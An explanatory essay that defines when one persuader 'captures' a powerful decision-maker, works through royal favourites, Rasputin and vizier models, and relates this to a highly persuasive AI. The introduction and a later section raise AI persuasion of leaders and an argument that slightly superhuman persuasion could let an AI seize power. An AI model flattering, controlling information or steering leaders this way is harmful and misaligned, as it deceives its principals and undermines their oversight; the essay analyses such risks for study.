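# How single advisers, fraudsters and cult leaders have captured powerful people, and what this suggests about a highly persuasive AI

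## What counts as capture by one persuader

There are many old stories of one person steering the consequential decisions of someone powerful. Many are about royal favourites, who held great power because a ruler trusted them, and the rest are about trusted experts, swindlers and cult leaders. In each one, a persuader gains a hold over a decision-maker. A persuader is someone who tries to steer another's decisions by what they say or show. A decision-maker is someone whose choices bind many people or commit large resources, such as a ruler, minister, chief executive or large investor.

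People have begun to ask the same question about AI. In October, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to President Trump to ask whether he had been taking advice on his official duties from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted ordinary people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. An AI that could capture people as the most successful favourites did might matter even if only a few powerful people used it.

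Counting such cases takes a fairly strict definition, because nearly every leader takes advice and nearly every adviser hopes to influence someone.

### Three conditions

Capture is a state in which one persuader's word settles a decision-maker's important choices, and settles them differently from how the decision-maker would otherwise have chosen. A case counts as capture if it meets three conditions:

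- One source dominates. On the matters at stake, the persuader's word outweighs everything else the decision-maker hears.
- The decision differs from the one that the decision-maker would have made without the persuader.
- The decision-maker would object on learning the facts, including what the persuader knew, wanted and hid.

Without dominance, the definition would include anyone who ever swayed a decision. If a president hears six advisers and sides with the sixth, that adviser has changed her decision and may even have misled her. But he has to persuade her again next week, against five rivals eager to catch him in a mistake or a lie, whereas a persuader who dominates has no such rivals. Dominance can also be narrow, as when a king obeys his confessor about marriage but ignores him about war. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, makes the general point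 that "A has power over B" is not very informative until one adds the range of B's actions that A can affect. One way to become dominant is to make the target doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the persuader's, a tactic listed at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

Capture requires a changed decision because of what people ordinarily mean by power. Dahl gave the example of a man who stands on a street corner and commands every motorist to keep to the right. They all do it, but he doesn't control the traffic, because they would have done so anyway, whereas a policeman who sends the same cars down a side street does control it. Dahl argued that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do". Persuaders close to a ruler can easily get credit for decisions the ruler would have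 made without them, and much of the argument about Grigori Rasputin, the peasant healer at the court of Russia's last tsar, is about whether he changed any. It is also unclear whether Grok changed Trump's decision about Venezuela. Trump reportedly asked the chatbot how Venezuelans would react if American forces took President Nicolás Maduro, and got an encouraging answer. The forces seized Maduro some weeks later, but The Korea Times noted in *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

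The likely objection is what separates capture from being well advised. A patient who follows her surgeon lets one source dominate and chooses differently because of him, and most patients would be glad of it. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a similar test for manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports: the interference must be deceptive, and it must be "contrary to the putative will" of the person on the receiving end, meaning what that person would presumably want. Capture keeps the second half of Goodin's test and drops the first. A healer who sincerely believes in his useless remedy can capture a queen as thoroughly as a charlatan can. (Philosophers disagree about the parallel point for manipulation. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knows his reasons to be bad ones, while Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard.)

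To count as capture, the decision-maker has to object to having relied on the persuader, not just to the result. An honest and competent expert will sometimes be wrong, and a sensible minister who learns this will regret the outcome without feeling misused. This test is harder to apply when the persuader changes what the decision-maker wants. A convert who sees proof that the prophet lied may stay anyway. The best available fix is to ask whether the person would have objected before meeting the persuader, but people also change their values for good reasons, and no formula separates those changes from capture. Some cult cases will therefore remain arguable whatever the evidence.

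### Advice, delegation, bribery, blackmail and shared aims

Several more common kinds of influence look like capture from outside. Ordinary advice is the easiest to distinguish from it. A prime minister with no medical training may follow her chief medical officer's advice on everything about an epidemic. He is the dominant influence on her decisions, and they differ from the ones she would have made alone. But she employs him for that purpose, and she would keep following his advice if she knew everything he knows.

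Delegation means knowingly handing decisions to another person while keeping the power to take them back. This isn't capture, even though the ruler may not know or care what the delegate decides each day. It starts to turn into capture when the delegate also controls what the ruler hears, because a ruler who never hears a reason to dismiss the delegate is unlikely to do so.

Bribery and blackmail change what a decision-maker stands to gain or lose. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A briber interferes with options by attaching a payment to one of them, and a blackmailer by attaching a penalty. A minister who is bribed or blackmailed knows why he is choosing as he does, and a blackmailed minister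 objects from the start, without having to learn anything new.

Softer pressure is harder to classify. The encyclopedia's list of tactics includes sulking and threatening to withdraw one's friendship, either of which a favourite could use on a lonely king. If the king gives way because he cannot bear his friend's displeasure, he knows what is happening to him, so the case is closer to blackmail. It is closer to capture if the friendship was a pretence from the start, because the king doesn't know that.

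Shared aims probably produce the most convincing false cases. A king who already wants war will follow the advice of an adviser who wants it too. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the view that getting what you want without trying is luck, not power. Dahl ran into a practical version of the problem after he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence, using recorded votes from 1946 to 1954. He saw that a senator with no influence could come top by guessing how the majority would vote and voting the same way. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A historian reading council minutes has the same trouble with a courtier who guesses what the king wants and proposes it before the king speaks.

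An observer can also make the reverse mistake. In another of Dahl's examples, a company president announces every new policy and his senior staff comply at once. He seems to run the firm until someone discovers that the head of sales proposed each policy to him beforehand. Knowing who spoke first therefore helps, but the chameleon example shows that it doesn't prove who influenced whom.

None of these borders is sharp. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) calls separating manipulation from persuasion, coercion and force "both important and difficult", and the book chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition of manipulation will work. Capture is narrower, since there is always a particular decision to examine, but some of the same difficulty remains.

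### Three invented cases

Suppose a king who dislikes government gives a duke control of the treasury, the appointments and the foreign correspondence, and tells everyone to treat the duke's word as his own. Over ten years the duke settles thousands of matters, many of them not as the king would have done. If the king doesn't mind when he learns this, he has only delegated his power. But suppose the duke also opens the king's letters and burns the ones from provinces close to revolt. The king still believes, correctly, that he could dismiss the duke whenever he liked, but he would be furious if he knew about the letters. The duke has captured him on the matters those letters concerned.

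Suppose a transport minister has decided to close a railway line. She interviews three economists, hires the one who favours closure, and quotes his report in every speech. He has not captured her, even if the newspapers call him the man behind the closure, because she would have closed the line without him. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, fears that AI will play this part for leaders, returning their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Such an adviser may still change the outcome by strengthening a leader's resolve. If the minister would have dropped the plan after the first protests, and held on only because of the report, then the economist did change the outcome. Whether he captured her depends on how far she relied on him alone, and on whether she would object to anything he left out.

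The manager of a family fortune puts a fifth of it into a fund that turns out to be a fraud. She met the founder once, at a dinner. She invested because four careful friends had done so and because a former ambassador sat on the board. She would not have invested otherwise, and she objects when the fund collapses, but the founder's own word had little influence on her. She relied on social proof, taking other people's trust in him as evidence that he deserved it. She was defrauded but not captured, which may also be true of the rich and well-connected people who trusted the financier Bernard Madoff or the blood-testing company Theranos. But if one of her four friends invested first, on the founder's word and against his own accountant's advice, that friend meets all three conditions for capture, and his mistake led everyone else to invest.

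### Counterfactual influence and base rates

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a decision-maker decided and what they would have decided without the persuader. For a single decision nobody can observe the second part. Dahl handled this with probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the chance that B does it if A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then

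M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one, M is 0.3. M is zero when A's action makes no difference, and negative when it makes the outcome less likely. Dahl imagined a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

Experimenters can estimate both probabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who had talked to a persuader with people who had chatted about a neutral, non-political topic, and counted only the difference between the two groups as the persuader's effect. Historians almost never have a comparison group, so they have to infer what the decision-maker would have done without the persuader from what the decision-maker was planning beforehand, what rivals were urging, and what similar people did in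 similar positions.

A base rate is how often something happens in a defined group of cases, including those in which it did not happen. Suppose that 1,000 advisers each urge a different minister to cancel a dam, and 120 of the ministers cancel. Among 1,000 similar ministers whom nobody lobbied, 100 cancel. The advice raised the chance of cancellation from 10 per cent to 12 per cent, so M is 0.02. If the advice led no minister to keep a dam he would otherwise have cancelled, it caused about 20 of the 120 cancellations, though to an onlooker it would seem to have caused them all. Suppose that 16 of those 20 ministers either heard a range of opinion or got sound advice that they would still stand by. The other 4 relied on one adviser and would object if they knew the facts. The base rate of capture is therefore 4 in 1,000 attempts, or 0.4 per cent.

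If a historian writes a book about the ten most notorious of these advisers, and all four captures are among the ten, the capture rate in the book will be 40 per cent, a hundred times the true rate. Better scholarship on the ten would not correct this, because the true rate also depends on the advisers the book leaves out. Even if the historian established beyond doubt which four were captures, the book would be the same whether there had been 100 attempts or 100,000, although the base rate would be 4 per cent in the first case and 0.004 per cent in the second.

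Those people are hard to find. An astrologer whom the king sends away after one audience may appear only in an account book, if at all, while one who ruins a kingdom is remembered in trials, memoirs and plays. A list of famous cases also omits persuaders who succeeded without being noticed, and Dahl's head of sales would never have become famous. Failures probably far outnumber these quiet successes, so famous cases probably make capture look more common than it is, but this is a guess about missing cases that we can't confirm from the list.

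The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues from Hitler, Bonaparte and Lenin that an AI would need only slightly more than human powers of persuasion to gain enormous power. All three men succeeded, at least for a time. The essay responds to the objection that they were lucky in their timing by arguing that luck was not the only factor, since people can deliberately destabilize a stable society. That may be true, but plenty of revolutionaries have tried to do this, and the argument needs a count of them. To calculate a success rate, researchers have to choose the group before looking at outcomes. They could count every confessor who served a dynasty, for example, or every founder who pitched to one investment firm in a given year.

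## Rulers who handed power to a favourite

The royal favourites of Europe between about 1550 and 1700 come closer to being a countable group than most famous cases do, because there were many of them and historians have studied them side by side. One such study is *The World of the Favourite* (1999), a collection of essays edited by John Elliott and Laurence Brockliss. Patrick Collinson, a historian of Elizabethan England, reviewed it for the London Review of Books. He judged that one person from outside the royal family commonly dominated the government in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He thought this was more common than rule by a council or by a king who really was his own chief minister.

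That is an experienced historian's impression, not a count. If he is right, and if these men had captured their rulers, then capture was a normal way of running a European state for several generations. But if the rulers knowingly handed over work they didn't want, the favourites are mostly examples of delegation, and we learn much less from them about how easily a persuader can take control.

Spaniards called a royal favourite a *privado* or *valido*. Dukes and Princes' *Lerma, Olivares and Haro* (2021) describes the valido as a mixture of prime minister and personal servant, and names three who monopolised power under Philip III and Philip IV. The Duke of Lerma was the first, and historians can trace his rise in some detail.

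### Lerma

Francisco Gómez de Sandoval y Rojas, the future Duke of Lerma, was a nobleman in debt. In 1585 he wrote to Philip II that he would have to leave court for his Valencian estates unless the king helped him. The reply was discouraging, partly because Philip's closest servants didn't want another rival near the king. So Lerma turned to the heir, who was seven. *Las varias vidas del Duque de Lerma* (Feros, 2013) describes a long campaign of gifts and flattery, with help from some of the prince's servants. By the early 1590s many people in the palace thought Lerma was closer to the prince than anyone. Philip II's favourites got rid of him in 1595 by sending him to Valencia as viceroy, but he was back two years later and the prince still liked him. Philip II died in September 1598.

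This method was openly recommended to courtiers. Humanities' *The King's Favorite* (2008) quotes the Spanish writer Antonio de Guevara, who in 1539 advised the courtier to "visit, serve, suffer, make himself visible, and persevere". The courtier should also find out whether the prince liked music, hunting or fishing, and then like it too. He resembles Dahl's chameleon, the senator who looks influential because he votes with the majority, except that the courtier agrees in order to gain real influence later. A prince who has known a man for thirteen years and found that they like all the same things has some reason to trust him, and no easy way to discover that the man was pretending.

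The new king made Lerma a duke and told every institution of government to obey Lerma's orders as if they came from the king. Lerma received the councils' papers, discussed them with Philip in private and passed on the answers. He also ran the king's private chamber and stables, which kept him near Philip indoors and out. He put relatives and clients into posts at every level, though Feros warns that not every senior official was one of them. Digital History's *Lerma and the beginning of the valimiento* describes a court under a single faction, where nobody could rise without being Lerma's ally or dependant. His family's income rose from 20,000 ducats a year in the mid-1580s to 150,000 in 1618.

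People most associate Lerma with the decision to expel the Moriscos, Spaniards of Muslim descent whose families had converted to Christianity. Spain drove out about 300,000 of them between 1609 and 1614. Lerma had opposed expulsion several times. But he and his allies had wanted a settlement with the Dutch rebels since at least 1603, and a powerful part of the political elite hated the idea. Philip approved the expulsion on the day that Spain signed a twelve-year truce with the Dutch. In 1617 Lerma said that the expulsion had been meant to make up for the truce and quieten its opponents.

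Even with that admission, it is hard to say how much Lerma changed. Officials had been arguing about the Moriscos for decades, and some churchmen had long wanted them expelled. The historian José Martínez Millán, whom Feros quotes, thinks Rome's influence was decisive, but Feros attributes the decision to a tense moment that was dangerous for both Lerma and the king. If Feros is right, Lerma probably affected the timing more than the policy.

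Lerma's fall took years. Critics blamed him for corruption among his allies, for the crown's bankruptcy in 1607 and for taking authority that belonged to the king. His son, the Duke of Uceda, worked against him with the royal confessor, Luis de Aliaga, whom Lerma had introduced to the king. In March 1618 the pope made Lerma a cardinal, which protected him from prosecution, and in October Philip ordered him to leave the court. His secretary, Rodrigo Calderón, had no such protection and was executed in 1621.

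### Olivares and Buckingham

Gaspar de Guzmán, Count-Duke of Olivares, rose the same way a generation later, by joining the household of Lerma's next target, the young prince. The prince became Philip IV in 1621, at fifteen, and Olivares remained the dominant minister until 1643. He took over the private chamber and the stables, as Lerma had, and went further in filling the government with his own clients. Meanwhile, he ran a propaganda campaign that portrayed Lerma as a usurper who had emptied the treasury. He disliked the words *privado* and *valido* and preferred to call himself a minister.

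Historians can trace policies to Olivares with more confidence than to Lerma, because Olivares wrote long memoranda and Lerma rarely wrote anything down. One of Olivares's policies was the Union of Arms, a plan of the mid-1620s under which every kingdom of the Spanish monarchy would raise and pay for a fixed share of a common army. Until then Castile had carried most of the burden. The Catalans resisted, and in 1640 both Catalonia and Portugal revolted while Spain was already at war with France and the Dutch. Philip dismissed Olivares in January 1643.

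George Villiers, later Duke of Buckingham, came from the minor English gentry. In 1614, courtiers who wanted to bring down James I's favourite, the Earl of Somerset, began putting the handsome young Villiers in front of the king. James fell for him. Villiers was Lord Admiral within five years and a duke within nine, and people who wanted an office or a title usually had to go through him. In 1623 he travelled to Madrid with James's son Charles to arrange the prince's marriage to a Spanish princess, and negotiated with Olivares in person. They came home without her and pressed for war. James had wanted peace with Spain throughout his reign, but he broke off the talks in 1624, and the two countries were at war by the end of 1625.

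By then James was dead and Charles was king. Buckingham survived the change of ruler, which few favourites managed, because he had also won over the heir. His expeditions against Cádiz and the French island of Ré both failed. When the House of Commons tried to impeach him in 1626, Charles dissolved Parliament to save him. Two years later a discontented army officer, John Felton, stabbed him to death in Portsmouth.

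### Why so many rulers had one

In a 1974 article, the French historian Jean Bérenger pointed out that all-powerful ministers rose at about the same time in France (Cardinal Richelieu), Spain and England. He argued that this was no coincidence, because governing had become so complicated that someone had to stand between the king and his subjects. He found the more obvious explanation unsatisfying, that hereditary monarchy puts some people on the throne who aren't up to the job and need someone to do it for them. Philip III is the usual example of such a king. I. A. A. Thompson, a historian of Spain, treats the valido as a stage in the shift from a private royal bureaucracy to a public one.

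The argument from complexity has some merit. Feros describes how, in the last years of Philip II, Spanish writers were already urging the king to put a small private council between himself and the institutions of government. Philip was not a weak king, yet he too came to favour one adviser, Cristóbal de Moura, above the rest. But the argument explains the timing less well than Bérenger hoped. Collinson asks what made the great cardinals of the previous age, such as Henry VIII's minister Thomas Wolsey, so different from Richelieu. Favourites also appeared outside Europe. *A Global Social History of Princes, Courts and Elites* (Duindam, 2024) compares courts across Europe and Asia and finds that chamber servants, concubines and eunuchs could at times wield enormous power simply because they saw the ruler so often, and could also keep ministers away from him. In eighteenth-century China, the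 ageing Qianlong emperor had a famous favourite, Heshen. If favourites turn up under such different governments, the growth of the European state can explain at most why some European favourites became chief ministers.

A king could run a complex government without a chief minister. Richelieu and Cardinal Mazarin had run France for decades as chief ministers before Louis XIV governed it himself. His government was hardly simpler than his father's, yet he wrote in his memoirs that he had "resolved above all not to have a prime minister".

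Two further explanations suggest that a favourite was useful even to a capable king. The historian Linda Levy Peck stresses patronage. More and more people wanted offices, pensions and titles, but the crown had no more to give, so some people were bound to be disappointed. Collinson compares relying on a favourite to fitting a cistern with one large pipe instead of many. If Buckingham hands out the posts, courtiers fight over access to him, and the king stays out of the dispute.

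The favourite could also take the blame. Lerma and his allies openly presented this as a benefit, since the favourite would protect the king from his subjects' complaints. The philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon advised that a king should let his favourites fall in order to protect himself. Conrad Russell suggested that the Stuart kings' mistake may have been failing to replace Buckingham rather than promoting him. After Buckingham was murdered, people had nobody but Charles to blame for Charles's policies. Charles was slow to sacrifice his later ministers, and he was executed in 1649.

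These explanations are compatible. A growing government created a lot of work, and a king's character determined how much of it he gave to one man and how closely he supervised him. The explanations affect how many of these cases count as capture, because a king who appoints a favourite to manage job-seekers and absorb public anger knows what he is doing.

Collinson also doubted that "favourite" names a single kind of person. Sir Christopher Hatton came to Elizabeth I's notice by dancing well, while Robert Cecil learned administration from his father and started near the top. Contributors to the same book disagreed about Cecil's father, Lord Burghley, who was Elizabeth's chief minister for most of her reign. Brockliss counted him as a minister-favourite, while Paul Hammer set him apart from courtier-favourites such as the Earl of Essex. Collinson wrote that a category with room for Wolsey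 and the nineteenth-century Austrian statesman Metternich becomes "fairly useless elastic". Feros, also in the book, argued that people at the time would not have understood such fine distinctions, because to them all the various words meant someone who had the king's confidence and therefore played a large part in government. That definition may be good enough for describing a court, but anyone estimating how common favourites were has to decide whether to count Burghley, and historians disagree about him.

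### Delegation, with some exceptions

Brockliss concluded that most minister-favourites were not intimates of their rulers, and that the relationships were "more of business than affection". Peck disagreed, calling intimacy the key to a favourite's power, and the careers of Somerset and Buckingham fit her view well. But if Brockliss is right about the majority, the popular picture of a besotted king and a scheming friend describes a minority of cases. One would expect a business relationship if a ruler was delegating, but it doesn't prove that he was, because a ruler can depend completely on a minister he doesn't much like.

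Philip III very clearly delegated power to the Duke of Lerma when he ordered officials to obey the duke as they would obey him. But he kept the right to make final decisions, and his written answers to his councils show him using it. He sometimes followed other ministers and approved policies that Lerma opposed, especially after 1611. He eventually took his power back, which also does not fit the older view of him as a puppet king.

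The court's move from Madrid to Valladolid in 1601 is a better example. Digital History's *Valladolid and the displacement of the court* attributes the choice mainly to Lerma. Madrid's overcrowding was a respectable reason to leave, but Valladolid soon proved too small. The city was close to Lerma's estates and full of his contacts. Moving there also let him limit how often the king saw relatives who disliked him, especially Philip's grandmother, the Empress María, and his wife, Queen Margaret. The court stayed for five years. Lerma's advice seems to have settled a large decision that the king would probably have made differently without him, and the move shut out people who might have warned the king.

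We will probably never know whether Philip would have minded, because Lerma preferred to settle business with him in conversation, which left no record of what Lerma told him. Philip almost certainly noticed that his grandmother was still in Madrid, and he may have been glad of the distance. By one account, he pardoned a list of prisoners and exiles on his deathbed in 1621 but refused to include Lerma, which suggests he had come to feel misused. But by then Lerma's enemies had been at the king's side for more than two years, and Philip had heard their version of events. Valladolid is a plausible case of capture on one subject, within a long and mostly deliberate delegation of power.

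Buckingham's war with Spain is harder to classify. James changed a policy he had cared about for twenty years, and there is no proof that Lerma made Philip do the same over the Moriscos or the Dutch. But James knew what Buckingham and Charles wanted, and they pressed for it loudly. If he gave way because he couldn't bear to quarrel with the two people he loved most, this was closer to emotional blackmail than to capture. Charles already shared Buckingham's aims.

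Niccolò Machiavelli warned of a different danger, that a foolish prince might get good advice by putting himself in the hands of one very able man, but the man would soon take his state. Humanities finds no sign that Lerma or his successors tried to do so. One reason may be that they had little chance of keeping a throne. Duindam notes that nearly everywhere only members of a ruling family could inherit, and that rulers therefore watched their own brothers closely or sent them away. A duke with no royal blood was safer to trust. His power also depended on the king's. In a more generous passage of his memoirs, Louis XIV wrote that a chief minister protects the king's rights because he enjoys them himself.

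### Elizabeth I's several favourites

Elizabeth I, who ruled England from 1558 to 1603, divided her favour among several people. Burghley handled much of the government's business for forty years. Robert Dudley, Earl of Leicester, was her closest friend at court, and his stepson Essex partly inherited that position. Hammer prefers a contemporary's account, which contrasted Buckingham's position with Elizabeth's practice of showing equal favour to several people who wanted very different things.

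It is uncertain how far Elizabeth planned this. Sir Robert Naunton wrote in 1633 that she made factions and weakened them as she saw fit, but he was writing with Buckingham in mind. Simon Adams has since shown that Burghley and Leicester cooperated for much of the reign. Elizabeth's councillors were often united, partly by the need to work against policies she preferred. In 1587 they sent off the signed warrant for the execution of Mary, Queen of Scots, without telling Elizabeth. Having many advisers protected her from depending on any one of them, but it protected her less when they agreed with each other and kept information from her.

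The arrangement also broke down. In the 1590s an ageing Burghley began to gather power for his family and to promote his son Robert, who stood in Essex's way. Attempts at compromise failed, the court split into two camps, and Essex eventually led a hopeless rising in London, for which Elizabeth had him executed in 1601. Having several favourites was evidently a safeguard only while none of them expected to take all the power.

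### Why insecure rulers choose mediocre viziers

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked which man a king would choose as his favourite, while historians mostly ask why he gave one man so much power. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach writes in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that theirs was the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Egorov and Sonin call the ruler's right-hand man a vizier, after the chief ministers of Islamic courts.

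The mechanism is easiest to follow in a simplified version with made-up numbers. A plotter asks the vizier to help overthrow the ruler. If the vizier joins a strong plot, it succeeds and he receives a reward R. If he joins a weak one, it fails and he suffers a loss L, perhaps his life. If he refuses, the ruler survives and pays him w. Let p be the chance, as the vizier sees it, that the plot is strong. He betrays the ruler when

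pR − (1 − p)L > w

Suppose R and L are both 100, w is 20, and half of all plots are strong. The vizier then needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that a plot is strong before he joins it.

A mediocre vizier judges correctly whether a plot is strong or weak 55 per cent of the time. Joining a plot that looks strong to him is worth 55 − 45 = 10, which is less than his pay, so he would stay loyal to almost any ruler. A competent vizier is right 90 per cent of the time. Joining a plot that looks strong to him is worth 90 − 10 = 80, which is more than his pay, so he joins. Half of all plots will look strong to him and nine in ten of those will succeed, so 45 out of every 100 plots bring down the ruler.

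Suppose a competent vizier raises 50 more in revenue each year than a mediocre one, and the throne is worth 1,000 to the ruler. A secure ruler who faces a plot in 2 per cent of years loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 1,000 = 9 a year by employing the competent vizier and gains 50, so he should hire him. An insecure ruler who faces a plot in 40 per cent of years loses 180, so he should not. He could try to buy the competent vizier's loyalty by raising his pay from 20 to 80, but that costs 60, which is more than the extra 50 in revenue. Loyalty is even harder to buy if another enemy might overthrow the ruler before payday. If the odds of that are even, the ruler has to promise 160 for the promise to be worth 80. The insecure ruler therefore picks the mediocre vizier.

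In a later model, Egorov and Sonin use the same trade-off to explain catastrophes such as Mao's Great Leap Forward. Repression makes a ruler safer from day to day, but it also gives him more to lose if he falls. He then cares even more about loyalty and even less about competence, and his decisions get worse. Subordinates who know better have no chance of stopping those decisions.

In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author described the original paper's model as a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work and is often no use for precise forecasts. Lerma's modest talent seems to fit the model. The writer Juan Vitrián praised him in 1643 for being middling in his talent for government and moderate in his ambition, and cited Thucydides for the view that middling minds govern best. But Philip III had liked Lerma since childhood, and there is no sign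 that he chose him for being too dull to join a coup. Olivares seems to fit less well, because he was much more forceful and Philip IV still kept him for 22 years.

The model's larger gap on the question of capture is that its vizier can't persuade the ruler. He obtains information about plots and acts on it, but he can't change what the ruler believes about the Dutch, the treasury or the vizier himself. The ruler also knows how competent each candidate is, whereas Guevara's whole method was to control the ruler's impression of who was competent. The only harm a vizier can do in the model is to join a plot, so one who serves for life and bends every decision to his family's advantage counts as perfectly loyal. A ruler could therefore follow the model's logic exactly, choose a man who will never overthrow him, and still be captured by that man.

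### Rulers who appoint nobody

Egorov and Sonin assume that the ruler has a vizier and ask what sort. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja model a ruler who meets candidates of varying competence and decides whether to appoint one at all. In this model, the threat comes from the vizier himself, who may seize power. If he succeeds, he becomes the ruler and must decide whether to appoint his own vizier.

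That last change gives competent viziers an extra reason to rebel. In their summary for *Models of Autocracy*, a 2026 American Economic Association conference session, the three point out that a competent man is also better at preventing coups once he is in power, so he expects to keep the throne for longer. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, explains why the vizier might rebel at all. He and the ruler have a bargain that no court will enforce. If the ruler breaks it, a coup may be the vizier's only way out, because the ruler may treat resignation as a betrayal and have him imprisoned or killed.

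The model produces three kinds of ruler, each with a historical example:

- Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years in the 1970s, had no regular right-hand man. An incompetent ruler can't count on winning a struggle with his vizier, and keeping the vizier content would cost more than the help is worth. Ruling alone is also likelier when holding power is very lucrative, because a vizier will want the money for himself.
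- Stalin had Vyacheslav Molotov, who was capable enough to be useful and not brilliant enough to be dangerous. Gehlbach thinks that rulers who appoint someone generally choose from this middle range.
- Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, relied for most of his fifteen years in power on the very able İsmet İnönü. Atatürk was able enough himself to take the risk. He was also lucky that such a man was available, and Gehlbach regards partnerships like this as exceptions.

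This partly explains why some rulers have a dominant minister and others don't, which the earlier model couldn't explain. But it fits modern dictators better than hereditary kings. Lerma, for example, could not have made himself king of Spain. Louis XIV also ruled without a chief minister, and no one attributes that to incompetence like Amin's.

This model also leaves out persuasion, and in one respect the omission matters more here. The model assumes that the ruler looks for a vizier and assesses each candidate, but Lerma sought out a future ruler aged seven and spent thirteen years cultivating him before there was any post to fill. The model also assumes that a ruler without a vizier decides for himself. But someone can have great influence without an appointment, as people feared Rasputin had at the Russian court, and a ruler who has dismissed all his competent ministers may have nobody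 left to tell him that his healer is a fraud.

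## Whether the adviser changed the decision

Grigori Rasputin held no post in the Russian government and signed no orders, so historians have to infer his influence from decisions that other people made. Cartwright's *Grigori Rasputin* traces that influence to the haemophilia of Alexei, the heir to the throne. Rasputin, a peasant and self-styled holy man from Siberia, met the family of Tsar Nicholas II in 1905, and Alexei's mother, the Empress Alexandra, came to believe that he could help her son. Once, when the doctors had given up hope and the court had drafted the announcement of Alexei's death, Rasputin telegraphed that the boy would live and that the doctors should not bother him too much. Alexei recovered, and he recovered from a second crisis after Rasputin came in person and told the family not to worry.

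This gave Alexandra some reason to trust Rasputin about her son's health, but hardly any to trust him about who should be interior minister. Nicholas was less devoted to Rasputin, but said that he liked to talk to him when in doubt and always felt at peace afterwards. Nicholas forbade anyone at court to speak badly of Rasputin, and churchmen who did so in public risked banishment to a remote monastery. Nicholas was therefore unlikely to hear much against Rasputin, but this doesn't show that Rasputin changed what he did.

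### War, command and ministers

Going to war in 1914 was the most important decision of Nicholas II's reign, and he made it against Rasputin's advice. Rasputin, who supposedly controlled the tsar, had written to him that Russia would drown in her own blood. Rasputin was in Siberia that summer, recovering after a peasant woman stabbed him in the stomach. He might have been more persuasive in person, but that possibility isn't evidence that he influenced the decision.

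Rasputin and Alexandra next encouraged Nicholas to do something he already wanted to do, although this decision looks much more like capture. In August 1915, after a series of defeats, Nicholas dismissed his commander-in-chief, Grand Duke Nicholas, and took command of the army himself. Rasputin and the grand duke disliked each other, and Alexandra pressed her husband to make the change. Most of the ministers begged him not to. But Nicholas had wanted to lead the army when the war began, and his ministers had talked him out of it. The chance that he would take command without Rasputin's encouragement, p₂ in Dahl's notation, was already high. M, the amount Rasputin added to that chance, can't be larger than 1 − p₂, so if p₂ was 0.8, M was at most 0.2. Rasputin and Alexandra may still have hastened the decision or made Nicholas firmer about it.

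The ministerial appointments are the best evidence that Rasputin mattered. With Nicholas away at headquarters, Alexandra took a large part in choosing ministers, who changed so often that critics called it "ministerial leapfrog". Russia had four prime ministers between January 1916 and January 1917. Cartwright is confident that Rasputin got government positions for friends, but treats as rumour the larger story that Rasputin took bribes and decided who rose and fell.

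In September 1916 Alexandra wrote to Nicholas that Rasputin begged him to make Alexander Protopopov minister of the interior. Nicholas replied that Rasputin's opinions of people were sometimes strange and that he would have to think about it, but he soon appointed Protopopov. He might have chosen him anyway, since Protopopov was a deputy chairman of the Duma, the Russian parliament, and had respectable support. In November Nicholas wrote to Alexandra that he had decided to remove Protopopov, and asked her not to bring Rasputin into it. She pleaded with him by letter and then at headquarters, and Protopopov kept his job until the revolution. The November episode is more revealing because Nicholas had written down what he intended to do before Alexandra pleaded with him, and historians rarely have such a record.

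Alexandra changed her husband's mind in November, and she fits the definition of capture better than he does. She wrote to him that their salvation lay in Rasputin. Rasputin was careful about what she learned about him. A book extract in Literary Hub cites General Globachev, the security police chief responsible for Rasputin's safety, who saw him go from very drunk to apparently sober when he heard that the palace had telephoned. Rasputin behaved well in front of Anna Vyrubova, the empress's companion, because he knew that she reported everything. He called her a gramophone record that he sent to the court.

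It is harder to say whether Alexandra would have objected to the truth. Plenty of people told her that Rasputin was a fraud, and she didn't believe them. She had some reason to distrust them, because many of the stories about him were false.

### The damage from rumour

Enemies of the tsar handed out leaflets and lewd cartoons in which Rasputin slept with the empress and her daughters. Others claimed that he was influencing military decisions, or that a pro-German faction had formed in the government (Alexandra was German by birth). Cartwright calls these last two claims unfounded. Even the best-known scandal may be an invention. Rasputin supposedly got drunk at a Moscow restaurant in March 1915, exposed himself and spent a night in a cell, but neither the police reports nor the restaurant's staff confirmed it.

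False stories can have real effects if people act on them. The Literary Hub extract argues that tales of corruption and of debauchery with the empress so demoralised the officer corps that hardly anyone defended the tsar in the revolution of early 1917. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, whom Cartwright quotes, thought the Rasputin affair did the most to destroy the monarchy's prestige. Both judgements are hard to test, because the same officers had also lived through more than two years of a disastrous war, and the extract itself accepts that the damage to the regime was cumulative. But an officer deciding whether to risk his life for the tsar would act on what he believed about the palace, whether or not Rasputin had ever changed an appointment.

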